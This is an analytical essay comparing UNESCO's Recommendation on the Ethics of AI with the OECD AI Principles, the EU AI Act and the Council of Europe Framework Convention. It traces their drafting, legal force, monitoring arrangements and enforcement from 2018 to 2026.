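# UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI compared with the OECD Principles, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

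## 2018 to 2019: Azoulay's case for UNESCO and the OECD Principles

Governments have produced four widely cited international texts on artificial intelligence since 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted ten principles in May 2019 (the OECD Principles). UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation) in November 2021. In 2024 the European Union enacted its Artificial Intelligence Act (the Act), and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened a Framework Convention on AI (the Convention) for signature. Audrey Azoulay, a former French culture minister who led UNESCO from 2017 to 2025, launched the UNESCO text and argued that UNESCO had a role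 the other organisations could not fill.

### Three kinds of legal instrument

The OECD Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation are both recommendations, which create political expectations but no legal duty to comply. The OECD adopted the Principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) under Article 5(b) of its founding convention, which allows it to make recommendations to its members. OECD decisions, by contrast, bind every member that does not abstain. Countries that accept an OECD recommendation are called adherents, and they expect one another to do their best to carry it out.

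UNESCO's General Conference, where all member states sit, adopts a recommendation for the whole membership, so no state has to join individually. According to UNESCO's working document *Toward a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics*, states do not ratify such norms. UNESCO invites them to apply the norms at home and report periodically on what they have done.

A treaty such as the Convention binds only the states that consent to it. A government signs to show that it intends to join, then ratifies to accept the obligations. The treaty takes effect once enough parties have ratified it. The obligations fall on the states, which must implement them in their own law.

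Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) that, under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation such as the AI Act applies in every member state without national implementing law. It binds companies as well as governments, and individuals can rely on it in ordinary courts. None of the other three texts binds private firms directly.

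### Azoulay's case for UNESCO

Azoulay first set out her argument before any of the four texts existed, in *Towards an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the United Nations (2018) published in its magazine UN Chronicle on 21 December 2018. She wrote that businesses, science academies, governments and civil society groups were all calling for an ethical framework, but that their efforts lacked coordination. Because the technology crosses borders, she argued, thinking about it had to be global too. Otherwise, each actor would take the principles that suited it, in a "pick-and-choose" approach to ethics.

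That argument supports having a global forum, and the article gives three further reasons why it should be UNESCO. The first is experience. UNESCO had written a declaration on the human genome in 1997 and a broader one on bioethics in 2005, both framed in terms of human rights, and its advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology (COMEST) had reported on robotics in 2017. The second is the breadth of UNESCO's mandate. Azoulay pointed to AI in teaching, the reconstruction of damaged heritage, environmental and underwater research, and matters of free expression and access to information. The third is inclusion. Azoulay wanted Africa to take part "upstream", in the making of AI, and not only to receive its benefits. The other priorities were gender equality and skills for young people. UNESCO held the first debate in the series, on AI and Africa, in Morocco that month.

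The bioethics precedent is the strongest of the three. It is good evidence that UNESCO can bring very different countries to agree on a text about a new and contested science. But both documents are non-binding declarations, and the United Nations article gives no evidence of what they changed in laboratories or hospitals. Azoulay also wrote that the world should "regulate" AI so that it conforms to fundamental rights, which UNESCO has no power to do. Her concrete proposal was only for regional debates that "could eventually lead", if member states agreed, to a set of key ethical principles.

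Director-General Azoulay was more insistent ten weeks later, when she opened a conference at UNESCO's Paris headquarters on 4 March 2019. She said that "the time is more than ripe" to define ethical principles for AI, and that the issues it raised "are not technological" and concern our own humanity. Speech Technology's *Participants at Global UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence Urge Rights-based Governance* also reports that Ángel Gurría, the head of the OECD, spoke of working with UNESCO in a concerted effort. Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, a senior UN official, warned that states were coming to prefer non-binding agreements and that "we cannot rely on everyone to be good." His warning applied to both UNESCO and the OECD.

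Azoulay announced at the conference that UNESCO could now build on a preliminary study on AI by COMEST. The study recommended that UNESCO write its own standard-setting instrument, according to the press release reprinted in UP' Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance*. It was due to go before UNESCO's Executive Board in April to open a dialogue with member states.

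That same month UNESCO had to explain where it stood among the other organisations in the field. The boldest version of its claim is in the programme for a UNESCO session in Geneva on 10 April, included in *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency: "Today, no global ethical framework or principles for AI developments and applications exist." ITU's *Session 195 transcript* shows that the sentence was also spoken at the session. UNESCO presented itself as a universal forum and an honest broker whose task was ethical rather than technical debate. Karine Perset, an OECD economist, sat on the panel six weeks before the OECD adopted its own principles.

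### The OECD Principles

The OECD had started earlier and moved faster. Its digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group, seven months before Azoulay's article. More than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft on 14 and 15 March, less than two weeks after the Paris conference, and ministers adopted it on 22 May.

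The text has two halves. The first contains five principles for "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals that play an active part in the life of an AI system, from design to retirement. In the wording now in force they run as follows:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. People involved with AI should steer it towards good outcomes for people and the planet, such as reducing economic, social and gender inequalities and protecting natural environments.
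- Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Fairness and privacy come under this heading too. AI actors should observe all of these throughout a system's life and build in safeguards such as the capacity for human oversight.
- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Where "feasible and useful", they should get a plain account of what led to its output, and anyone whom the output harms should have enough information to challenge it.
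- Robustness, security and safety. Systems should function appropriately in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions, and people should be able to override, repair or switch off a system that risks causing undue harm.
- Accountability. AI actors should answer for the proper working of their systems, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every phase.

In the second half, the OECD recommends that governments invest in research and open datasets, foster an ecosystem of data, computing power and connectivity, and shape a policy environment in which firms can test systems under controlled conditions. Governments should also build skills, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards. Much of this is economic policy, and the preamble includes the hope of turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in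 the global marketplace". Phrases such as "as appropriate" recur throughout, and no principle identifies a use of AI that governments ought to ban, so adherents have wide room to judge their own compliance.

The 42 original adherents were the OECD's then 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as listed in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, noted at the time that the adherents included the United States but not China or several EU members, among them Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus.

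The number of adherents has grown slowly since then. Colombia and Costa Rica have become OECD members, bringing the organisation to 38, and by December 2023 the non-member adherents were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. With the European Union, that made 47 adherents by the time of the 2024 revision, as OECD's *Evolving with innovation* confirms. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). The OECD's overview page still gave 47 in early 2026, but that figure seems to omit Saudi Arabia, so the true total is probably 48.

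The Principles reached more countries through the G20, a forum of the largest economies that, unlike the OECD, includes China. Its leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles at Osaka in June 2019, a month after the OECD vote. Cole (2024), in *AI Regulation and Governance on a Global Scale*, found that the G20 repeated both halves of the OECD text but dropped its definitions. G20 leaders reaffirmed the commitment, which is political and not legally binding, at New Delhi in September 2023.

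#### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD has amended the text twice. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an AI system. The 2019 version covered machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", which did not fit chatbots that generate text well. Under the new version, a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", those outputs include content, and the objectives may be implicit. This may be the most consequential sentence in the document because, although the OECD text is non-binding, the definition has helped set the scope of binding ones. The OECD (2024) reported that both the Act and the Convention had adopted it, and an OECD press release of May 2024 also listed Japan and the United States as users.

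The second revision, of 3 May 2024, changed the principles themselves but kept their number at ten. Ministers added language on disinformation and on intentional or accidental misuse, specified what information AI actors should disclose, and inserted the passage on overriding or decommissioning a system that behaves in undesired ways. They made environmental sustainability an explicit aim. They also moved traceability and risk management under accountability, where the listed risks now include those to labour and intellectual property rights.

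### What the OECD has measured

The revision drew on a report that the OECD's council had ordered in 2019 to check, after five years, whether adherents were putting the Principles into practice. The OECD relied mainly on an ongoing survey in which national officials enter their own AI policies twice a year. By January 2024 the survey's database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 from adherents, counting the EU. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD concluded that adherents were implementing the Principles.

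These figures show policy activity but do not establish that governments implemented the Principles. A government that published an AI strategy in 2021 might well have done so without them, and 170 of the initiatives came from jurisdictions that had never adhered to them. A count of policies also does not show whether any AI system became fairer or safer. The named cases are better evidence. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the Principles in their national strategies, Denmark and Ireland wrote them into public-sector guidelines, and Israel and the United Kingdom reflected them in their cross-sectoral principles.

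The OECD also sent delegates a questionnaire in December 2023, and the answers were franker. Most who replied saw benefits, but some had trouble turning such broad values into practical measures, and several thought the Principles would not be enough to address AI's risks without regulation. Some asked for a proper mechanism to monitor progress. Of the 46 adherents, only 17 ranked the opportunities of generative AI and only seven ranked its risks. The report states that "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks, but the chart beside that finding is based on those seven responses.

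Later tools have widened the monitoring without closing this gap. In a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the OECD (2026) reported that the database covered over 2,200 initiatives from more than 88 jurisdictions and organisations, about double the total of early 2024. In February 2026 it also published a technical paper on an index for tracking implementation. The index combines 28 indicators for OECD member countries and is built around the five recommendations to governments (OECD, 2026). It therefore scores research, skills and the policy environment, but not the values in the first half of the text, such as fairness and accountability. It also excludes adherents outside the OECD, such as Brazil and Egypt. The OECD planned to release an interactive version towards the end of 2026.

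Costa Rica started a project for an implementation toolkit after concluding that many developing countries lacked the means to turn the OECD Principles into policy, according to remarks by Marlon Avalos, a Costa Rican official, reported in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*. The OECD (2026) released the toolkit in June 2026, after workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. Governments can use it to assess themselves and find examples from elsewhere. It "does not grade policies", according to the OECD's FAQ page, *AI Policy Toolkit*. The next full report to the OECD's council is due by May 2029.

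### Did a global framework already exist?

UNESCO's statement in April 2019 that no international principles for AI existed was defensible at the time, since no intergovernmental body had yet adopted any. But the OECD's committee had already approved a finished draft, and by the end of June the governments of the world's largest economies, including China's, had endorsed a common list of principles, so the claim was no longer true.

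Only the "global" part of Azoulay's case for UNESCO still holds. None of the 42 original adherents to the OECD Principles was African, and Egypt was the only African country to have joined by the end of 2023. South Africa was the only African country in the G20. The OECD lets non-members adhere, and it reports that its partnership of governments and experts on AI has included India, Serbia and Senegal since 2024, but a country that adheres later accepts a text that others have written. Azoulay's demand that Africa be involved from an early stage addressed this problem, but the OECD process of 2018 and 2019 did not meet that demand. Cole applies the description "first truly global" only to the Recommendation, which UNESCO adopted when it had 193 member states. UNESCO's membership was not universal in 2019 either. The United States did not rejoin until July 2023, so the country with the leading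 AI companies took part in drafting the OECD's text but was not a member of UNESCO when it drafted its own.

UNESCO's other answer was about subject matter, and the OECD's wording partly supports it. The ten principles deal with education mainly as skills and training for work, and with science mainly as research investment. They do not cover heritage or languages. But the OECD text included gender, the environment and human rights from the start, so the contrast between an ethical body and a technical or economic one was less clear than UNESCO's session programme implied.

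The "pick-and-choose" argument is the hardest to settle in UNESCO's favour. A second set of non-binding principles gives governments more principles to choose from, unless it absorbs the first set or comes with stronger means of follow-up. The OECD has made a similar point ever since, and its 2026 submission to the UN mentions the need to avoid duplication several times. Azoulay's reply depended on what UNESCO's members would agree to write and whether they would act on it.

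## 2021: what UNESCO's members adopted and what it asks of them

In November 2019, UNESCO's members decided at the General Conference that an international standard on AI ethics was "timely and relevant", and asked Azoulay to bring a draft to the next session in 2021, in the form of a recommendation. A treaty would have been harder to pass, because the rules of procedure in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) require a two-thirds majority for a treaty but only a simple majority for a recommendation.

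### Drafting and adoption

In March 2020 Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, as their chair, according to UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*. Forced online by the pandemic, they finished a first version in about six weeks. UNESCO invited comments on it from June to August. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists more than 800 responses to the online consultation, about 1,000 participants in regional meetings and workshops, and over 50,000 comments.

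Governments took over the experts' draft in September 2020. Only 48 member states sent written comments on it, as Linda Geingos of Namibia, the rapporteur, noted in UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Delegates from 102 member states then met online for a week in April 2021 and another in June. Observers included the United States, which was not then a member. The delegates made so little progress in April that they added 12 days of talks before the June session. In those 12 days, they spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

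The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. All 193 member states backed it, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Only about half had taken part in the negotiating sessions, and a quarter had commented in writing.

That was still a wider group than the one that wrote the OECD Principles, and African participants had prominent roles. The chair of the experts was South African and the rapporteur was Namibian. The text also contains at least one African idea. When the British delegation asked where paragraph 23, on human interconnectedness, had come from, the answer was ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. This is good evidence that UNESCO met Azoulay's demand for African involvement "upstream", at least in writing norms. But paragraph 23 is also among the vaguest in the document.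 It calls for an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity", and it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a government had complied.

### What governments changed

Governments softened the experts' draft in several places. The experts had written that shared ethical standards could help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms across the globe". Some delegations objected that nobody had a mandate to harmonise AI law and that a variety of national rules might be useful. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) refers only to "developing AI-related norms". The change was a setback for Azoulay's case against a "pick-and-choose" approach.

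Delegates also shortened the preamble, mainly because they disliked long lists. One list they removed named the OECD's text and the G20 principles drawn from it, and that list now appears only in an annex to the rapporteur's report. Members had stressed that the Recommendation should complement existing instruments and not duplicate them, but the adopted text never mentions the OECD Principles, so it doesn't help governments that have accepted both to fit them together.

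The best-known change came from Russia, which asked to add the words "on a voluntary basis" to the paragraph that recommends the text to member states. Several delegations thought this was already implied, but they accepted the words. Russia also objected that the chapter on monitoring was premature and that evaluating countries was not UNESCO's job. Many members disagreed, but the negotiators had already limited UNESCO's practical help to "interested Member States".

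The lack of legal force also helped delegations that wanted strong wording. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, partly because the text was non-binding. For similar reasons, delegates limited how far they softened the passage on companies. They also kept a reference to the "precedence" of human rights, which Iran and Russia wanted to delete, and protection for whistle-blowers, despite both countries' concerns. States would probably have fought much harder over these sentences in a treaty.

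### Values, principles and policy areas

UNESCO declined to fix a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology. It describes AI systems as those that can process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some element of reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. The OECD's revision of its own definition in 2023 supports this reasoning, and UNESCO's looser description needed no such change. But the description does not show where AI stops and ordinary software begins, so it is of little use to someone drafting a law.

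The Recommendation covers every stage of an AI system's life, including trade and financing, from research and design through deployment to "disassembly and termination". The term "AI actors" includes researchers, companies, universities, public bodies and end-users.

The content comes in three layers. At the top are four values: human rights and dignity; the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these more concrete:

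- proportionality and do no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration

Many of these headings resemble those in the OECD Principles, but some of the detail goes further. Under proportionality, whoever uses AI should justify using it at all, and the method should have a rigorous scientific basis. People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a designated staff member who can correct it. As a rule, people should not hand life and death decisions to AI systems. UNESCO accepts that principles can conflict, but it does not rank them and leaves conflicts to be assessed case by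 case within the limits of human rights law.

In the third layer, UNESCO turns the principles into tasks for governments in eleven policy areas, which take up 81 of the 141 paragraphs. The areas are ethical impact assessment, governance, data policy, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being.

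### What the Recommendation adds to the OECD Principles

Culture is the clearest addition. UNESCO encourages governments to preserve endangered and indigenous languages with AI, and to study how automated translation and voice assistants might hasten their disappearance. UNESCO says governments should also work with technology companies so that recommendation algorithms make local content easier to find, and assess how AI affects the owners of works used to train it, a question the OECD took up only in 2024.

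The difference on gender is mostly in the level of detail. UNESCO's Recommendation has a separate chapter on it, under which states should set aside public money for gender-responsive schemes, include a gender action plan in their digital policies, and promote women's participation in research teams and on company boards. Russia objected to the phrase "gender diversity" in this chapter, but the other delegations kept it.

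The environmental chapter covers energy use, carbon emissions and the mining of raw materials for AI hardware. It states that governments should ensure developers favour methods that need less data and energy, and that "AI should not be used" where the environmental harm is disproportionate. That conclusion is firmer than anything in the OECD Principles.

The Recommendation refers to poorer countries throughout, and gives the most technologically advanced states a "responsibility of solidarity" towards the least advanced. It recommends funding and easier travel so that people from low- and middle-income countries can take part in international discussions of AI. It also recommends that companies from countries with ethical standards for AI respect those standards when they export to countries that have none. Otherwise, a firm could follow ethical standards at home and sell products abroad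 that don't meet them.

Some of the more unusual provisions, adopted a year before ChatGPT's release, concern relations between people and machines. Users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system that imitates one. They should also be able to refuse the interaction and ask for a human. Governments should study the long-term psychological effects of such systems on children and develop guidelines that cover chatbots and companion robots.

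The policy chapters list dozens of tasks without deadlines, budgets or priorities, so a government with a small budget cannot tell which to do first. Governments confined the Recommendation to ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate", a restriction that the experts had not included. The experts had also listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises, where the adopted version has "dual use", the usual term for technology with both civilian and military applications.

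### Legal force and the duty to report

The content of the Recommendation applies "on a voluntary basis", but membership of UNESCO brings some binding duties because the organisation's constitution is a treaty. Under Article IV of UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), each member must submit a new recommendation to its competent national authorities within one year of the end of the session that adopted it, which for the AI text meant by 24 November 2022. Under Article VIII, members must also report on what they have done about recommendations, at times that the General Conference sets.

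As with the AI text, UNESCO (2024) described reporting on three other recommendations as a requirement for all member states in an evaluation of its work on culture, although the recommendations are not legally binding.

These duties are only procedural. A government could meet them by sending the text to the relevant ministry and later reporting that it had decided to take no action. The General Conference considers the reports and puts its comments in a general report, which goes to member states and the United Nations. The UNESCO rules of 1996 provide for no further step.

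Nothing further happens to a state that ignores the Recommendation. UNESCO's constitution sets no penalty for members that disregard a recommendation or fail to report on it, although those that fall too far behind with their contributions normally lose their vote in the General Conference. Article I also prohibits UNESCO from intervening in essentially domestic matters. States remain bound by any human rights treaties they have ratified, and under paragraph 141 the Recommendation does not alter those obligations. If a government's use of AI violates the right to privacy, for example, the legal case against it rests on those treaties.

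Paragraphs 131 to 134, on monitoring, add little pressure on states. Each state should "credibly and transparently" monitor its own policies, according to its own conditions and constitutional arrangements. UNESCO "can contribute" methods, including the readiness assessment and the ethical impact assessment. States "may wish to consider" setting up an ethics commission or an observatory. Suitable indicators "should be developed", but the paragraph does not assign this to anyone.

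UNESCO has since presented these provisions as a strength of the Recommendation, arguing that other international instruments lack comparable monitoring chapters and practical tools. The tools do address the difficulty some OECD adherents had reported in putting broad values into practice. But states choose whether to use them, and a government that wants to avoid scrutiny is unlikely to do so.

### Azoulay's claims and the surveillance objection

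Azoulay presented the Recommendation to journalists in Paris on 25 November 2021. She recalled that many people had thought agreement among 193 states would be "extremely hard if not impossible", and called the result an "important victory for multilateralism" (IPS, *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI*, 2021).

Her formal statement, quoted in UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, began, "The world needs rules for artificial intelligence to benefit humanity." She called the Recommendation "a major answer" because it set the first global normative framework and gave states "the responsibility to apply it at their level". She said UNESCO would help them do so and ask them for regular reports.

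The two halves of that statement are in tension. If each state applies the rules voluntarily and at its own level, governments can choose the parts they like, which is close to the behaviour Azoulay had criticised in 2018. Still, choosing from a text they have all accepted is some progress. UNESCO also adjusted its claim to be first, now citing the previous lack of "universal standards", which is easier to defend than its statement of April 2019.

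The last sentence of paragraph 26 attracted the most attention: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or supposed trustworthiness, often in ways that affect how the authorities treat them. UN News overstated the sentence's force when it reported that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" both practices. The verb is "should", the whole text is voluntary, and UNESCO defines neither practice, so a government can maintain that its own cameras and databases serve some narrower purpose. The rapporteur recorded disputes over many paragraphs but none over this sentence, perhaps because governments agreed with it or expected it to have no effect on them.

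Within days, IPS pointed out that the text did not bind member states, which included countries known to use AI for mass surveillance, often against minorities and dissidents. Other outlets named China, which had the world's largest surveillance system and 16 of the 20 most heavily surveilled cities, according to figures from the British research firm Comparitech cited in South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. The consultancy Trivium China remarked in *Isn't it AIronic* (2021) that English-language media had "scoffed" at China's support. But Politico reported that this was the first time China had backed an international organisation's principles against AI mass surveillance, according to the summary in Monitaur's *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021).

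In a brief reply, UNESCO officials acknowledged "difficult conversations" during the negotiations, but said that member states realised the world needed the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction. Gabriela Ramos, the assistant director-general in charge of the text, told the South China Morning Post that such technologies were invasive and infringed human rights, but she did not name any country.

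This reply did not answer the objection, because a step in the right direction still requires governments to change what they do, and UNESCO gave no reason to expect that they would. A better defence is that binding terms would probably have kept out the states with the largest surveillance systems, so the text would not have been global. Because those states accepted the Recommendation, campaigners and other governments can at least hold them to it, although it sets up no procedure for bringing a complaint.

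## 2024 to 2026: the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Unlike the Recommendation, the two European texts of 2024 create legal duties and provide for complaints. But the Convention has not taken effect, and the EU has postponed some of the most demanding parts of the Act.

### Which companies and systems the Act covers

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is an internal market law that sets common rules for AI products across the EU's 27 countries. It also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

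Under Article 2, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces online, the Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers deployers (organisations that use AI systems) inside the EU, and foreign providers and deployers if people use the system's output in the EU. A Californian firm that sells AI recruitment software to a Spanish employer therefore has to comply, as does an Indian contractor that uses AI to screen applicants for that employer.

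The EU AI Act's duties depend on the risk an AI system poses. Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) originally banned eight practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, the mass collection of face images from the internet, and emotion recognition at work or school. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow exceptions.

High-risk systems are the tier below the banned practices. Some are safety components of products that already need outside checks, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in an annex, including education, hiring, welfare, policing, migration and the courts. Providers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They must also show that a system conforms to the rules before they sell it, although they can do this assessment themselves for most of the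 listed purposes. A provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk despite serving a listed purpose, but it must then document its reasoning and register the system so that a regulator can check the decision later.

The Act's lighter duties concern transparency. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text. The Act requires little of most other systems beyond support for staff training.

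The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance.

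### The amendments of July 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves the main dates as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
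| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and formal powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and the marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems that serve the listed purposes |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

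The lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. These are real difficulties, but public bodies were responsible for part of the lateness.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system on the market before its deadline is exempt from the new rules until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling units of the same model. Companies now have 16 more months to bring recruitment or credit-scoring systems to market under this exemption.

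The same amendments made the Act stricter in one area. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers purpose-built "nudification" apps, and also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

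### Who enforces the Act

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments also made it the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a bank's credit-scoring software. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, demand access and make a company's promises legally binding.

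Fines depend on the breach. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a company that uses or sells a banned system can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the ceiling is €15 million or 3%. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the same ceiling for providers of general-purpose models, so a provider with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

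Enforcement of the EU AI Act has begun gently. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's preferred first step, with formal powers held in reserve. The office sent requests for information to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, a step that GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* calls a first for enforcement of the Act. A fine would take longer, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

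In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexual images made with its Grok tool. This is the best-known recent case on AI-generated images, but the Commission opened it under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the Digital Services Act as the closest precedent for the AI Office. That law's main duties took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. The article also argues that a central enforcer avoids the uneven practice of the 27 national authorities that police EU data protection law. This argument is fair for general-purpose models but weaker for high-risk systems, because most of those stay with national authorities, some of which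 were set up late.

### Who wrote the Convention

The Council of Europe adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Its member states negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other states. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the rest were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The preamble refers to a "globally applicable legal framework", but no African government took part. UNESCO's process was clearly better by the standard Azoulay set in 2018.

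UNESCO and the OECD both attended the treaty negotiations. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) lists the Recommendation and the OECD Principles among the texts the drafters took into account. It credits the OECD with the treaty's definition of an AI system but credits UNESCO with nothing comparable.

### Public bodies, private companies and exemptions

Article 3 of the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) treats governments and companies differently. Each party must apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The drafters understood "public authority" to include every level of government, down to municipalities.

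For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the Convention's main principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, a party need not pass new legislation and may use voluntary measures.

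There are three exemptions:

- National security. Parties need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. Ordinary police work stays within the treaty.
- National defence. The Convention does not cover it at all.
- Research and development. The exemption lasts until a system becomes available for use, and it does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

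The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. CAIDP, a research and advocacy group, saw this unequal coverage as a potential loophole. The criticism is persuasive because private companies develop most leading AI models, and a government could meet its obligation by encouraging them to follow a voluntary code.

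The drafters justified flexibility by citing the differences between the parties' legal systems and AI's wide range of uses. They expected governments that chose "other appropriate measures" to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise relates the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty. These reasons explain why parties might need different methods, but not why a person harmed by a private lender's algorithm should have weaker protection than someone harmed by a welfare office's. The choice also puts into a treaty something close to the "pick-and-choose" approach that Azoulay had criticised.

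The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three early declarations, which show how much choice parties have in dealing with private actors. Norway will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to them. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any, and the EU pointed to the AI Act.

### Remedies, risk assessment and follow-up

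The Convention requires parties to ensure that the use of AI respects existing human rights, but it creates no new ones. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, parties must ensure that it is documented and that the people affected have enough information to contest a decision. Those people must also be able to complain to a competent authority. Parties should seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

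Parties must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures should continue throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, include testing before first use. The Convention itself does not ban any use of AI, but if a government considers a use incompatible with human rights, it must assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed.

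Many of the treaty's obligations require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government may conclude that its existing law is enough. Each party must have at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, make recommendations and help to settle disputes. It cannot fine a party or order it to change its law, and the treaty provides only for negotiation and other peaceful means of settling disputes between parties. A party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

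This is still more than UNESCO's members accepted in 2021, because parties to the Convention would have to report on obligations that bind them.

### One ratification

None of these obligations is yet in force. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. On 23 October 2026 the treaty register showed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May.

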